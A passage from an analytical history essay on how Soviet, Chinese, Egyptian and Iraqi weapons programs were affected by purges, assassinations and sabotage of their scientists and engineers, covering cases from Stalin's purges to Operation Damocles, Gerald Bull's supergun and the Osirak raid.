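The Soviet Union had nothing like Germany's V-2, whose motor was 15 or 20 times as powerful as that of any liquid-fuel rocket the Soviets had built. Britain, with an economy as large as Germany's, and the much richer United States had no V-2 either, though they had not purged their scientists. Harrison concludes that if Soviet designers had been free to work, the country would have trailed Germany by much less in rocket aircraft but probably still would not have built a long-range missile.

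### The Kharkov physicists

The arrests went far beyond rocketry. On 21 October 1937 the police arrested the entire directorate of the country's main aviation institute, according to Aviation Week's *The Weekly Debrief*. More than 100 physicists were arrested in Leningrad over two years, according to a 2016 book review in the New Statesman.

The Ukrainian Institute of Physics and Technology in Kharkov was by then one of the world's leading physics centers (Tverytnykova and Gutnyk, 2022, *World Physics in Ukraine*). It attracted foreign as well as Soviet scientists. The history *Ukrainian Physical-Technical Institute (UFTI) in the 1930's* lists Victor Weisskopf, who later suggested kidnapping Heisenberg, among the foreigners.

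In late 1936 the head of the local university told Lev Landau, the institute's leading theorist, to grade his students less harshly. Landau refused and lost his professorship, and several colleagues resigned in protest. Physics Today's *Vadim Gorsky a forgotten physics pioneer* traces the later arrests to that protest, while The Ukrainian Week's *A hotbed of physicists* says the NKVD was already building a case in 1936 against a "counterrevolutionary" group around Landau. In November 1937 the police shot four of the institute's physicists. Lev Shubnikov had pioneered research at very low temperatures, Vadim Gorsky ran the X-ray laboratory, Lev Rosenkevich headed radioactivity measurements, and Valentin Fomin worked on nuclear physics. Landau had moved to Moscow, where the police held him for a year until Pyotr Kapitsa, the director of his new institute, vouched for him.

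The purge also gave a rival country a nuclear physicist. Fritz Houtermans, a German communist who had fled from Hitler and worked with Fomin, went to prison in December 1937. In 1940 the Soviet authorities handed him to the Gestapo. By 1941 he was working in a private laboratory in Berlin and had written a report explaining that a reactor could produce a new explosive for bombs. The report did Germany little good because the army did not intend to build the necessary plants.

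The Kharkov institute still had nuclear physicists after the shootings. In 1940 three members of its staff sent the Soviet military a proposal for a uranium bomb, and officials turned it down.

### The prison design bureaus

The NKVD put some of the engineers it had arrested back to work. The secret police ran design offices and research institutes staffed by convicts, which the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia's *Sharashki* dates to 1931–1955. Prisoners called such a place a *sharashka*, slang for a shady business.

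Most of these bureaus were small. In *Labour equivalent to a feat*, Nuriev estimates that the bureau at an aircraft engine plant in Kazan had 25 to 35 imprisoned specialists and 20 to 25 free employees. Larger bureaus held between 65 and about 100 specialists. The prisoners did the skilled design work. Free staff had to promise to talk to them only about the job and could not ask their surnames. The officers in charge often understood little of the engineering.

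Aleksei Charomsky's career shows how the Soviet system could waste a man's skill and then recover it. He designed diesel engines for aircraft, and when his engine had faults, the factory and the designers blamed each other. The police arrested him. The air force badly wanted diesel bombers, so the NKVD then made him chief designer of a prison bureau and had him fix the same engine. He succeeded, and an improved version went into long-range bombers after his release.

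Korolev entered the system because his former teacher, Andrei Tupolev, named him. Stalin had ordered Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer and himself a prisoner, to list engineers who would be useful to the aviation industry. One prisoner remembered 25 names on the list, and another remembered 200. In September 1940 Korolev left a Moscow prison to help design a bomber. Two years later he joined Glushko in Kazan, where they built small rocket engines to help propeller planes take off.

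Imprisoned engineers could earn their freedom through good work. Records described by the Iofe Foundation include a proposal to amnesty six artillery designers, on which Stalin wrote "I agree". Korolev and Glushko were among 35 engineers released in the summer of 1944. They had kept up their skills, but on tasks the police chose. Harrison estimates that Korolev lost six years of work in his own field.

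### The bomb of 1949

The Soviet Union had only a small atomic project until August 1945, when the news of Hiroshima led Stalin to order a crash program under Beria. The worst of the purge had come seven years earlier, so the NKVD had removed physicists before there was a crash program, and the field had time to train others. Igor Kurchatov and Yuli Khariton, the physicists who led the work, had never been in prison. Landau, who had been imprisoned, did calculations for them.

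Espionage helped a good deal. Klaus Fuchs's description gave Khariton's team a design they knew would work, and historians usually credit intelligence with saving a year or two. A lighter and more powerful Soviet design followed in 1951, so the country evidently had people who could have designed a bomb without Fuchs.

A shortage of uranium held up the first Soviet test. Khariton later recalled Kurchatov saying that the roughly 100 tons of uranium compounds Soviet teams had found in Germany saved about a year. The state also sent convicts to the mines. Zhores Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* counts 2,295 prisoners at the Central Asian uranium combine by August 1945, chosen from various camps for their skills. Because uranium supply set the schedule, a few more theorists from Kharkov would probably not have brought the test forward by much.

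In 1931, long before he wanted a bomb, Stalin warned that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the industrial powers and had ten years to catch up (Holloway, 2017). That ambition did not protect physicists from the purge in 1937, but by 1949 his need for the bomb did. Party ideologists were preparing a conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics, and Kurchatov is said to have told Beria that without those theories there would be no bomb. Stalin canceled the conference, reportedly remarking that they could always shoot the physicists later.

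### The satellite of 1957

The effect of state priority is clearer in Soviet rocketry, because experienced engineers were free for almost two years before their work received it. In October 1944, two months after his release, Korolev proposed two missiles with ranges of roughly 60 and 115 kilometers, but the aviation industry's leaders were not interested. That autumn they also disbanded a small team that was reconstructing the V-2 from wreckage found in Poland.

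The effort lost more people in February 1945, when a plane carrying a second search party to Poland crashed near Kiev and killed all twelve people aboard, including the director of the rocket institute. Vasily Mishin, a young engineer who had worked out much about the V-2 from the scraps, was supposed to be on the flight, but security officials had kept him off because his father had gone to prison for failing to report a joke about Stalin.

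In May 1946 Stalin signed a decree that gave rocketry a committee of senior officials, a factory, a research institute and a test range. Korolev became chief designer of long-range missiles. His copy of the V-2 flew in 1948, and seven of the twelve missiles launched reached the target. His own design, with a range of 600 kilometers, followed in 1949. The intercontinental rocket he tested in August 1957 was very large because it had to carry heavy Soviet bombs, so it could also put a satellite into orbit that October.

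Released prisoners led the work, with Korolev running the program and Glushko building the engines. Tikhonravov, whom the police had left alone, did the early studies for a satellite. Mishin and several others who also worked on the program had been too junior in 1938 to attract much notice, and had learned their trade in a wartime aircraft bureau.

German technology gave them a starting point. Harrison considers simply knowing that a V-2 was possible the most valuable thing the Soviet Union got from Germany, followed by the captured hardware and documents, and then the German specialists. He relies in part on the memoirs of Soviet engineers, whose pride gave them a reason to understate German help. War on the Rocks notes that the leading figures' memoirs barely mention the Germans. But the last Germans had gone home four years before the satellite was launched, which supports Harrison's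 ranking.

Korolev's death during surgery in January 1966 gives a hint about whether the Soviet Union would still have been first into space if he had died in Kolyma. Mishin took over, and the giant rocket meant to carry cosmonauts to the Moon failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. Korolev had been unusually good at managing ministries and rivals, and the program suffered without him. But the rocket was in trouble while he was still alive. The government had committed itself to a landing only in 1964, three years after the United States, and Korolev's quarrel with Glushko had left the project without the country's best engine designer.

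### The Cultural Revolution in China's weapons programs

The timing of China's hydrogen bomb makes it weaker evidence than is often claimed that a program can thrive in political chaos. Chinese theorists found a workable design in late 1965, several months before the Cultural Revolution began. A test in December 1966 confirmed the principle, and the full bomb exploded on 17 June 1967, only 32 months after China's first atomic test. There was already disorder in the laboratories by then, but most of the deaths came later.

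Much of the early violence took place in the Seventh Ministry of Machine Building, which made missiles. Its staff split into two factions, each named after a date in September 1966. *A Good Example of Persevering in Struggle by Reasoning*, an article by one faction, says that opponents beat up 230 of its members on 23 April 1967 and put eleven in hospital. Both sides wrote accounts like this to discredit each other, so the figures may be inflated.

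On 8 June 1968 men from one of the factions beat Yao Tongbin to death. He was a metallurgist with a British doctorate who ran the ministry's institute for missile materials. That October Zhao Jiuzhang, the geophysicist who had done most to persuade the government to build a satellite, killed himself after months of persecution.

Premier Zhou Enlai responded to Yao's death by ordering an inquiry and having officials list key specialists for soldiers to protect, by force if necessary. The army had already taken control of the ministry in 1967. The best-known scientist Zhou protected was Qian Xuesen, who had helped found American rocketry before returning to China to lead its missile work. Such lists favored people a premier would know by name and did little for the thousands below them.

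The worst persecution in the nuclear program took place at the weapons plant in Qinghai, on the Tibetan plateau, where China made its first bombs. From late 1969, military investigators treated accidents there as sabotage. Chinese accounts say the investigators had persecuted more than 4,000 employees by September 1971. More than 310 suffered permanent injuries, over 40 killed themselves, and the authorities executed five. Deng Jiaxian, who had led the theoretical work on the bombs, was among the scientists sent to Qinghai for political "study" in 1971. His biographers credit his rescue to C.N. Yang, a Nobel laureate and old friend who visited China that summer and asked to see him.

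Foreign analysts could see some of the damage. *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community during the Cultural Revolution*, a document in the CIA's files, reports harm to nuclear installations and the arrest of leading scientists. It also notes that the number of publications listed for subscription inside China fell from 650 in 1966 to 58 in 1968. China carried out seven nuclear tests between October 1964 and the end of 1967, and five in the next four years. Testing may have slowed partly because China had already achieved its urgent goal, the hydrogen bomb.

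### What arrived on time and what slipped

China launched its first satellite on 24 April 1970, in the target year planners had set in 1965, so the deaths of Yao and Zhao caused no visible delay. The deaths may have limited what the satellite could do, however. The original plan included scientific instruments, but managers simplified the satellite to be sure of a launch, and it did little more than broadcast a patriotic song.

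More difficult projects fell years behind. A 1965 plan called for four types of missile within eight years, ending with one that could reach the United States. That missile first flew in September 1971 but did not make a full-range flight until May 1980. China first launched a ballistic missile from a submerged submarine in 1982. Both projects needed new technology and parts from many factories, and the Cultural Revolution disrupted the factories as well as the laboratories. Universities also stopped admitting students in 1966 and did not restore normal entrance exams until 1977. Ten years of missing graduates were harder to replace than a chief designer, whose deputy could be promoted.

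| Program | Losses | State priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet rocket artillery | Leading designer shot | High | Ready by 1939 |
| Soviet rocket plane | Two leading designers imprisoned | Low | Flew about two years late |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Several physicists shot before the program began | Very high from 1945 | Tested in 1949 |
| Chinese hydrogen bomb | Few deaths before the test | Very high | Tested in 1967 |
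| Chinese satellite | Leading advocate and head of materials institute dead | Very high | Launched on schedule, in simpler form |
| Chinese intercontinental missile | Head of materials institute dead, long disruption | High | Full-range flight in 1980 |

Government priorities explain much of this. The Soviet Union finished the rockets it wanted even though it had shot their designer, and it neglected long-range missiles while Korolev was free and asking to build them. But priority did not keep China's intercontinental missile on schedule. The experts who were spared also mattered, most obviously in the satellite programs. Korolev and Qian, either of whom could easily have died, had an unusual ability to hold a huge organization together.

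The two explanations also overlap, because a state that wants a weapon has a reason to stop killing the people who can build it. Stalin had Tupolev list useful prisoners when war was coming, and Zhou sent soldiers to guard scientists after Yao's death. A foreign attacker would instead target the people on such a list. The Soviet and Chinese programs show that a determined state can recover from heavy losses once it decides to limit them, but they are weaker evidence that a program can recover when its enemies choose the victims and decide when to stop.

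The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. Stalin raised scientists' pay sharply in 1946, and physics remained a prestigious career despite the purge. Russia may now be having more trouble recruiting. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia's century of scientific autarky*, the authorities have arrested at least 12 scientists linked to hypersonic research, the study of flight at more than five times the speed of sound, for treason since 2018. T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* reports that young researchers are leaving the field, and some are giving up science altogether. Russia had already put its first hypersonic weapons into service by the end of 2019, so any damage is more likely to show in the next generation.

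## Israel and the German rocket engineers in Egypt, 1962 to 1965

Egypt hired a small group of West Germans in the early 1960s to build its rockets, whereas the Soviet Union and China had trained most of the engineers they persecuted and could train more. Israel tried to drive the West Germans out of Egypt with threats, bombs and a kidnapping. Better jobs in West Germany later drew some of them home. All the senior engineers had left by the summer of 1965, and the program never produced a usable missile.

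### What the Germans had built by July 1962

President Gamal Abdel Nasser concluded from the Suez war of 1956 that rockets could give Egypt military parity with Israel. Most of the engineers he hired came from a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart founded by Eugen Sänger, according to *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* (Riegler, 2014), a study based on Austrian, German and Swiss archives. Wolfgang Pilz, an engine specialist who had worked at Peenemünde, led the team in Cairo after Sänger dropped out. Heinz Krug, the institute's former manager, stayed in Munich and ran a company that bought valves, sheet metal and measuring instruments for the team.

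West Germany had agreed not to build rockets with a range of more than 32 kilometers, so the engineers had little work in their field at home. Egypt paid its leading foreign staff over 7,000 Swiss francs a month. In *Die Straße der Störche*, Hagemann (2023) also considers other possible motives, including hatred of Jews. Estimates of the rocket team's size range from about 10 to 35. Several hundred other Germans and Austrians were building jet aircraft south of Cairo, and newspapers often treated the two groups as one.

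In July 1962 Egypt, then officially the United Arab Republic (UAR), fired four rockets and paraded 20 more through Cairo. Nasser said they could reach just south of Beirut, which would put all of Israel in range. *The Advanced Weapons Programs of the UAR and Israel* (1963), an American intelligence report now in the National Security Archive, describes them as research rockets that Egypt was trying to turn into weapons. The larger type might carry 500 pounds about 370 kilometers. The smaller type had no guidance system and was virtually useless as a weapon.

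Guidance was also the main weakness of the larger rocket. According to a second American estimate, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *John F. Kennedy Administration* (1963), only about half of the missiles would land within 5 to 10 miles of their target. The estimate called their military value "trifling".

### Operation Damocles

In August 1962 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, obtained an order in which Pilz listed parts for 900 missiles. A Mossad report described "an atmosphere of near panic" in the agency, a phrase the Jerusalem Post used as the title of an extract from a book by the journalist Ronen Bergman. Isser Harel, the Mossad's director, knew the missiles' guidance system was too poor for mass production. He reasoned that Egypt could not fix it without the Germans, and decided to kidnap or kill them. American analysts also thought the program could not continue if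 the Germans withdrew.

The campaign became known as Operation Damocles. The Mossad had already sent threatening letters when Krug disappeared from Munich on 11 September 1962. In Bergman's account, Israeli agents took him to Israel, questioned him for several months and shot him on Harel's orders. IBTimes UK's *Otto Skorzeny* repeats a Haaretz story that Skorzeny, a former SS commando, killed Krug for the Mossad that year. But other accounts say the Mossad recruited Skorzeny only in August 1963, and Bergman quotes a Mossad report on Krug's interrogation, so his version is more credible.

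On 27 November a parcel bomb seriously injured Pilz's secretary, Hannelore Wende. Another exploded the next day in the rocket factory's mail room, killing five Egyptian workers and injuring ten. In February 1963 a gunman shot at Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist, in the German town of Lörrach, but the bullet lodged in his scarf. By then the campaign had killed at least six people, none of them an engineer designing the rockets in Cairo.

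The Mossad also pressured the engineers' families. On 2 March 1963 two men met the adult children of Paul Goercke, a senior engineer, at a hotel in Basel. They were Joseph Ben-Gal, an Israeli who said he worked for the education ministry, and Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had worked for Egypt for about four months before offering his information to Israel. Ben-Gal told Goercke's daughter that nobody could guarantee her father's safety unless he gave up his work by the end of the month. The Swiss authorities had listened in, and police arrested both men.

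West Germany asked for their extradition, but Switzerland refused and tried them for coercion. In June the court sentenced each of them to two months in prison. It was lenient partly because it believed Ben-Gal sincerely thought his country was in mortal danger.

### The Israeli dispute over the threat

Joklik had told the Mossad that Egypt planned to fill warheads with radioactive cobalt and to build two atomic bombs. Israeli experts doubted either plan was feasible, but Harel took the danger seriously. He persuaded three Israeli journalists to investigate the engineers, and their articles caused a panic. The press wrote about death rays and shells full of bacteria.

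Shimon Peres, the deputy defense minister, had the defense ministry and the armed forces review the evidence. They found no proof that Egypt was working on weapons of mass destruction and decided that Joklik was a fraud. He had once offered customers a radiation machine that existed only as a wooden model, and the Austrian police could not establish that he had ever earned a doctorate. Harel resigned on 25 March 1963. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion also quarreled with his foreign minister, Golda Meir, over the affair, because he wanted to protect Israel's growing ties with West Germany. Riegler counts this quarrel among the causes of Ben-Gurion's resignation in June.

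American officials suspected that Israel was exaggerating partly on purpose. A memorandum in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program* (1963), written three days before Harel resigned, suggests that the Israeli publicity reflected real concern but was also meant to justify the operations in Europe.

Other Israelis besides Harel rated the threat more highly than the Americans did. In May 1966, three years after he left, Israel told the United States that only a lack of gyroscopes kept Egypt from having 50 or 60 working missiles. The State Department disagreed, citing structural faults, guidance trouble and soaring costs as well (Jewish Virtual Library, *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, 1966). Still, Israel had some reason to worry about what Egypt intended. Pilz later described his job as a teaching contract that involved building training rockets, but training would not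 require 900 missiles.

### West German pressure and job offers

The West German government said at first that it had no legal power to bring the engineers home, because the constitution protected freedom of movement and choice of occupation. It also hesitated because the foreign ministry feared that a recall law would lead Arab states to recognize East Germany, and some officials expected Nasser to replace the engineers with experts from the Soviet bloc. According to the weekly Jungle World, a West German military attaché urged two engineers who wanted to leave Egypt in 1961 to stay.

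The government had more power over people whose work it paid for. In 1961, the transport minister demanded that the Stuttgart institute, which his ministry subsidized, dismiss everyone involved with Egypt. The Deutsches Museum's *Dokumente zum Ausscheiden Eugen Sängers und Irene Sänger-Bredts aus dem Forschungsinstitut* contains a notice dated 20 October 1961 ending Sänger's post as director. Sänger gave up his work in Cairo and later became a professor in West Berlin. But the same pressure made his colleagues' position in Stuttgart impossible, and they moved to Cairo permanently.

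On 26 March 1963, the day after Harel resigned, Hans Globke, a senior official in the chancellor's office, suggested finding the engineers other work instead. Suitable jobs were starting to appear anyway, as West Germany was expanding its rocket test site at Lampoldshausen and had joined a European project to build a satellite launcher. Riegler says the attractive pay and working conditions there drew back Goercke, his colleague Walter Schuran and five technicians.

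### When the engineers left

| Date | Pressure on the engineers | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Bonn threatens jobs at the Stuttgart institute | Sänger leaves; his colleagues stay in Cairo |
| September 1962 to March 1963 | Krug disappears; bombs, a shooting and threats follow | Joklik leaves; Pilz and Goercke stay |
| Spring 1964 | Egypt fails to pay some salaries and falls out with its main recruiter | About 100 foreign specialists start to go home |
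| Late 1964 | Better jobs are available in West Germany | Goercke and at least four others leave |
| June 1965 | Egypt has broken off relations with Bonn | Pilz leaves |

These dates make it unlikely that fear was the main cause. Goercke stayed for more than a year and a half after the deadline Ben-Gal had given his daughter. The attacks may have kept Pilz in Egypt. He said in an interview reported in JTA's *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites* that he had no plans to go home because the West German authorities had not done enough to guarantee his safety.

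Fear may still have had a delayed effect. Pilz's contract ran until the summer of 1964, and an engineer frightened in 1963 could have waited for his own contract to expire and then taken the first decent job at home. The men who stayed in Cairo denied that higher pay had lured anybody away. They also claimed that two Germans were applying for every vacancy, according to JTA's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt 500 Still at Work There*. They had an interest in playing down the losses, but new people were certainly coming. JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* reports that more than 120 Germans arrived around the end of 1964. At least some were aircraft technicians, who had less to fear from the Mossad than the rocket engineers.

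By the spring of 1965, at least 80 Germans had gone home within five months. JTA's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo Worked on Rockets* gives three reasons: inducements from the German government and industry, Egypt's lack of hard currency for salaries, and poor morale because of the dispute between Cairo and Bonn. It does not mention fear of attack. Money seems to have mattered most, since the engineers' pay in Egypt was becoming unreliable just as they could earn a good living in Germany.

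### Why the rockets failed

The engineers' departures cannot explain why the missiles did not work. In August 1962, before it had attacked anybody, the Mossad thought the guidance system was barely functional. In 1965 Austria's ambassador in Cairo heard that the rockets still had no guidance equipment. Most of the senior engineers had spent more than two of the years in between in Egypt without solving the problem. Guidance was therefore holding up the program, and it was already late when Damocles began.

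Krug's disappearance may have hurt the program more than the attacks on engineers did, because the program needed foreign parts as well as foreign experts. Its effect on deliveries is unknown. American analysts noted that many of the best European companies were reluctant to sell to Egypt in any case.

After Pilz left, Egypt reportedly hired two Americans to continue the work and bought precision instruments from East Germany. *Rocket Speed-Up In Egypt*, published by the N.Z. Press Association in January 1966, reported that the number of foreign experts in the rocket program had fallen from 65 to about 40 in a year. In June 1967 the West German foreign ministry learned that the last of these experts would soon leave and that the rockets were far from ready. Egypt had fired none in that month's war with Israel.

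Riegler thinks sabotage mattered less than the rocket program's technical faults, its overspending, and the weakness of Egyptian industry, which could not make precision parts. The aircraft program supports his view, because it failed even though it had far more foreign staff than the rocket program and its chief engine designer, an Austrian named Ferdinand Brandner, worked in Egypt until 1969. In 1965 Brandner's engine was still two years from completion and did not fit the airframe that another German team had designed. He cut his staff by half that year because of delays and because Egypt had run out of foreign currency. Egypt finally dismissed him and bought Soviet fighters, which were cheaper.

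Some Israeli officials had come to see the foreign experts as a drain on Egypt. In March 1965 they told Austrian diplomats that it would be a mistake to hire away Brandner's team or get rid of it. They argued that Nasser was wasting his money on bad aircraft and might replace the team with a better one from East Germany.

### The cost in relations with Bonn

Operation Damocles endangered Israel's relationship with West Germany, which was secretly sending it arms and had promised it $500 million in credit. Israel had kidnapped one German citizen and shot at another on German soil. Israeli leaders made the quarrel worse by publicly denouncing the West German government. Golda Meir told parliament that Germans were again serving the destruction of Jews, and Peres demanded that West Germany recall the engineers.

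The damage did not last. News of West Germany's arms deliveries to Israel came out in October 1964, and Nasser retaliated by receiving the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, in Cairo. Bonn stopped the deliveries but established diplomatic relations with Israel in 1965. Hans Speier's *Crisis and Catharsis in the Middle East, 1965* (1967) blames the crisis mainly on the arms and Ulbricht's visit. The agreement between the West German and Israeli governments reportedly also dealt with the engineers (JTA, *Israel Wins German Envoy's Agreement on Arms, Aid, Scientists*, 1965).

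Egypt fared worse in the quarrel. It broke off relations with Bonn and lost West German aid, which East German promises did not make up for. This made it harder for Nasser to pay and keep his German engineers.

### Why foreign contractors are easier to move

The engineers in Cairo could leave the program and go home. Their own country had a growing rocket industry, their contracts expired after a few years, and Egypt had to pay them in a currency it was short of. Peres told an Austrian newspaper in 1965 that most of the foreigners were there only for the money, though he thought the Nazis among them would be hard to persuade to leave. The Austrian foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, told his cabinet that the Austrians would return home sooner if tax law let them bring their earnings with them.

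A scientist working for his own government has fewer ways to leave than the Germans in Egypt had. There may be no other employer in his field, and his government may refuse to let him go abroad. Leaving could also mean giving up his home and being called a traitor. Egypt tried to stop some of the Germans from leaving, but they had their own government to return to.

Contractors are also easier to replace, as long as there is money to pay them. Egypt found German replacements within weeks in the winter of 1964 to 1965. But hiring them did not give Egypt a workforce that could run the program alone. Pilz had set up groups of Egyptian engineers in each specialty from the start and said that they did the practical work, but in 1967 West German officials still heard that the Egyptians lacked the knowledge to continue without the foreigners.

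## Gerald Bull's supergun and Iraq's nuclear scientists

Iraq under Saddam Hussein bought much of its weapons technology abroad, as Egypt had in the 1960s, when Israel attacked its German engineers. Project Babylon, Iraq's attempt to build the world's largest gun, ended within months of the murder of its designer, Gerald Bull, in March 1990. Iraq's nuclear program, however, grew to about 7,000 scientists after assassins killed three of its scientists around 1980 and Israel bombed its main reactor in 1981.

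### Bull's guns

Bull, a Canadian ballistics expert, wanted to launch satellites with guns, which he thought would be cheaper than rockets. He led the early research, Project HARP, in the 1960s. He also designed conventional artillery. His GC-45 field gun could fire a shell 25 miles, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and his clients included Canada, the United States, South Africa, Iran, China and Libya. He went to jail in 1980 for the South African sales, which broke an American arms embargo.

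Shortly after the Iran-Iraq war began in September 1980, the Iraqi government sent a private plane to Geneva to fetch Gerald Bull. He worked with Iraq for almost ten years. Project Babylon started in 1988 and involved three kinds of gun.

| Gun | Bore | Barrel length | Purpose | Progress by March 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby Babylon | 35 cm | 46 m | Testing the design | Built and fired; seals between barrel sections faulty |
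| Big Babylon (two planned) | 1 m | 156 m | Launching satellites, perhaps also bombardment | Parts on order or delivered |
| Smaller guns that crews could aim | 35 cm | About 30 m | Bombardment at up to 1,000 km | Planned |

Iraq claimed that the steel tubes it had ordered were for civilian use. Big Babylon would have made a poor weapon, because crews could not have turned or raised the barrel and the first shot would have given away its position. Iraq already had Scud missiles, which were far more effective. Only the guns that crews could aim might have posed a practical threat to Israeli or Iranian cities, and Iraq had not built any of them.

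### The murder and the seizures

On 22 March 1990 somebody shot Bull dead outside his apartment in Brussels and left the roughly $20,000 Bull had with him. The police never arrested anyone. Most people in the intelligence world suspect the Mossad, according to The Brussels Times' *Five assassination cases that still haunt Belgium*, but Israel has never confirmed it. A former senior Mossad official told the American broadcaster PBS in 1991 that the killing was "a state execution of an enemy of the state", but didn't say which state.

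Other theories blame Iran or Britain. Bull's son said his father had expected the Mossad to come for him, but letters The Independent obtained show that Bull also feared the British Foreign Office. He had armed so many governments that the motive remains uncertain. Whoever ordered the killing may have cared more about Bull's other work, for Iraq or for somebody else, than about the supergun.

Nineteen days later, British customs officers detained eight steel tubes bound for Iraq at Teesport (minister's reply, Hansard, 1995). The crates were labeled as containing parts for a petrochemical project, according to the South China Morning Post's *The supergun that never was*. Customs officers also arrested Christopher Cowley, a metallurgist who had worked with Bull, but the prosecution later collapsed. Officials in Greece and Turkey stopped more barrel sections on their way to Iraq, and officials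 in Spain and Switzerland seized other components at the factories.

The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Canadian Defense Report Says Iraq Could Still Have Supergun* reports that the manufacturers believed 44 more tubes had already reached Iraq. A full barrel had 26 sections, so 44 would have been more than enough for one of the two big guns. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Bizarre Story of Saddam Hussein's Failed "Supergun"* says that Big Babylon never reached Iraq. Both accounts can be true if Iraq received the barrel sections but never a complete gun.

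Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An international embargo followed, and early in 1991 a coalition led by the United States went to war with Iraq. In August 1991, UN inspectors found a giant gun barrel on a hillside in northern Iraq. Iraq admitted to the supergun project, and the inspectors destroyed the remaining hardware.

### Whether Bull's death ended the project

The seizures came nineteen days after Bull's murder, too soon to show whether Iraq could have continued Project Babylon without him, though people often credit the murder with stopping it. The seizures stopped some of the parts and alerted the governments whose companies made the rest, so no designer could then have finished the big guns on schedule. The seizures probably did not depend on the murder, because the British manufacturers had contacted their government about the orders in 1988, two years before Bull died.

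The murder may have mattered more to the smaller guns. Baby Babylon was already in Iraq and had fired, so it needed somebody to fix the seals more than new deliveries. The guns that crews could aim existed only as plans, and few people could have replaced Bull, who had worked on the underlying idea for about thirty years. A declassified Canadian intelligence report nevertheless concluded that Iraq might still have the knowledge to build a supergun, partly because other leading experts had worked on it.

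Bull's murder probably interrupted work on Big Babylon. The seizures then made the gun very hard to finish, whether or not Bull had a capable successor, and the war and the inspectors ended the project for good. Bull may have been indispensable, but Iraq invaded Kuwait little more than four months after his death, and the seizures and the war came too soon for anyone to tell whether the Canadian analysts were right. Iraq also still had the conventional guns he had already designed for it.

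### Attacks on the reactor project

Attacks on Iraq's nuclear program had begun more than a decade earlier. In 1976 Iraq signed a contract with France for a research reactor, which the French called Osirak, at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. When diplomacy and leaks to the press failed to change French minds, Israel turned to sabotage.

In April 1979, explosions damaged the reactor's core while it awaited shipment in the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer. Jordan and Whitlark report in *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* that in 1980 the Mossad allegedly bombed the home of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, as well as his firm, SNIA Techint, to warn Europeans who worked for Iraq. French and Italian companies kept exporting to Iraq despite the threats and bombings.

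In June 1980 somebody killed Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian nuclear engineer who worked for Iraq, in a Paris hotel room. Most accounts blame the Mossad, which may also have killed two Iraqi engineers. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* concludes that the three deaths had no material effect on Iraq's nuclear program. This is probably mainly because French contractors, who did not depend on el-Meshad, were building the Osirak reactor. France delivered the first highly enriched fuel the month after he died. The article estimates that destroying the reactor's core in 1979 would have delayed the reactor by years.

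Saddam removed some of his own best scientists. He imprisoned Hussain al-Shahristani over alleged links to a banned party, and then imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, who had complained about the arrest. By early 1981 the program was drifting, probably more because of these arrests than because of the assassinations, though it also lacked money, organization and clear instructions.

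### What Israel destroyed at Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had begun operating. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian but left Iraq's nuclear scientists alive. Iraq's response therefore shows how a ruler may react to an attack, but provides little evidence of what happens when a program loses its experts.

How much the raid achieved depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter collected widely differing estimates, all of which assume that Iraq could have evaded the inspectors. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium.

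| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | About 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more skeptical, and estimated that making enough plutonium for one bomb would most likely take 10 to 30 years. Evading the inspectors would also have been difficult. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, planned regular visits and cameras. Making plutonium would have used up extra fuel, which France supplied and could cut off. Reiter therefore thinks Iraq would have got little or nothing from Osirak.

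### How the program grew after 1981

Saddam released Jafar in September 1981 and told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. Jafar went on to run the program. The bombing thus led Saddam to give a neglected program a clear goal, a lot of money, and its leading physicist back.

The strongest case that the raid backfired is *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) by the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used several new Iraqi sources and interviewed Jafar and other scientists. She found that Iraq had no real nuclear weapons program before the raid. Its scientists had explored the possibility, but they had no organization, staff or budget dedicated to a weapon. The attack triggered a secret program, and ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

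According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. The encyclopedia article *Operation Opera* quotes a participant who remembered the same budgets and the same 7,000 people, so Reiter's numbers may come from one man's memory. But the later figures have independent support. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay 1992), written by two American scientists who took part in the UN inspections, estimates that Iraq had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and had spent $5 billion to $10 billion over the decade. The pre-raid figures are less certain, so the exact rate of growth is too.

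The raid may also have helped recruitment. One Iraqi quoted by TRT World recalled that the bombing infuriated his colleagues and that they were "practically forming a line" to join. Iraqis had a reason to blame Israel for a program that broke their country's treaty commitments, so their testimony alone would not prove much. But captured Iraqi records support it, according to CSIS's *What to Know About the Israeli Strike on Iran*.

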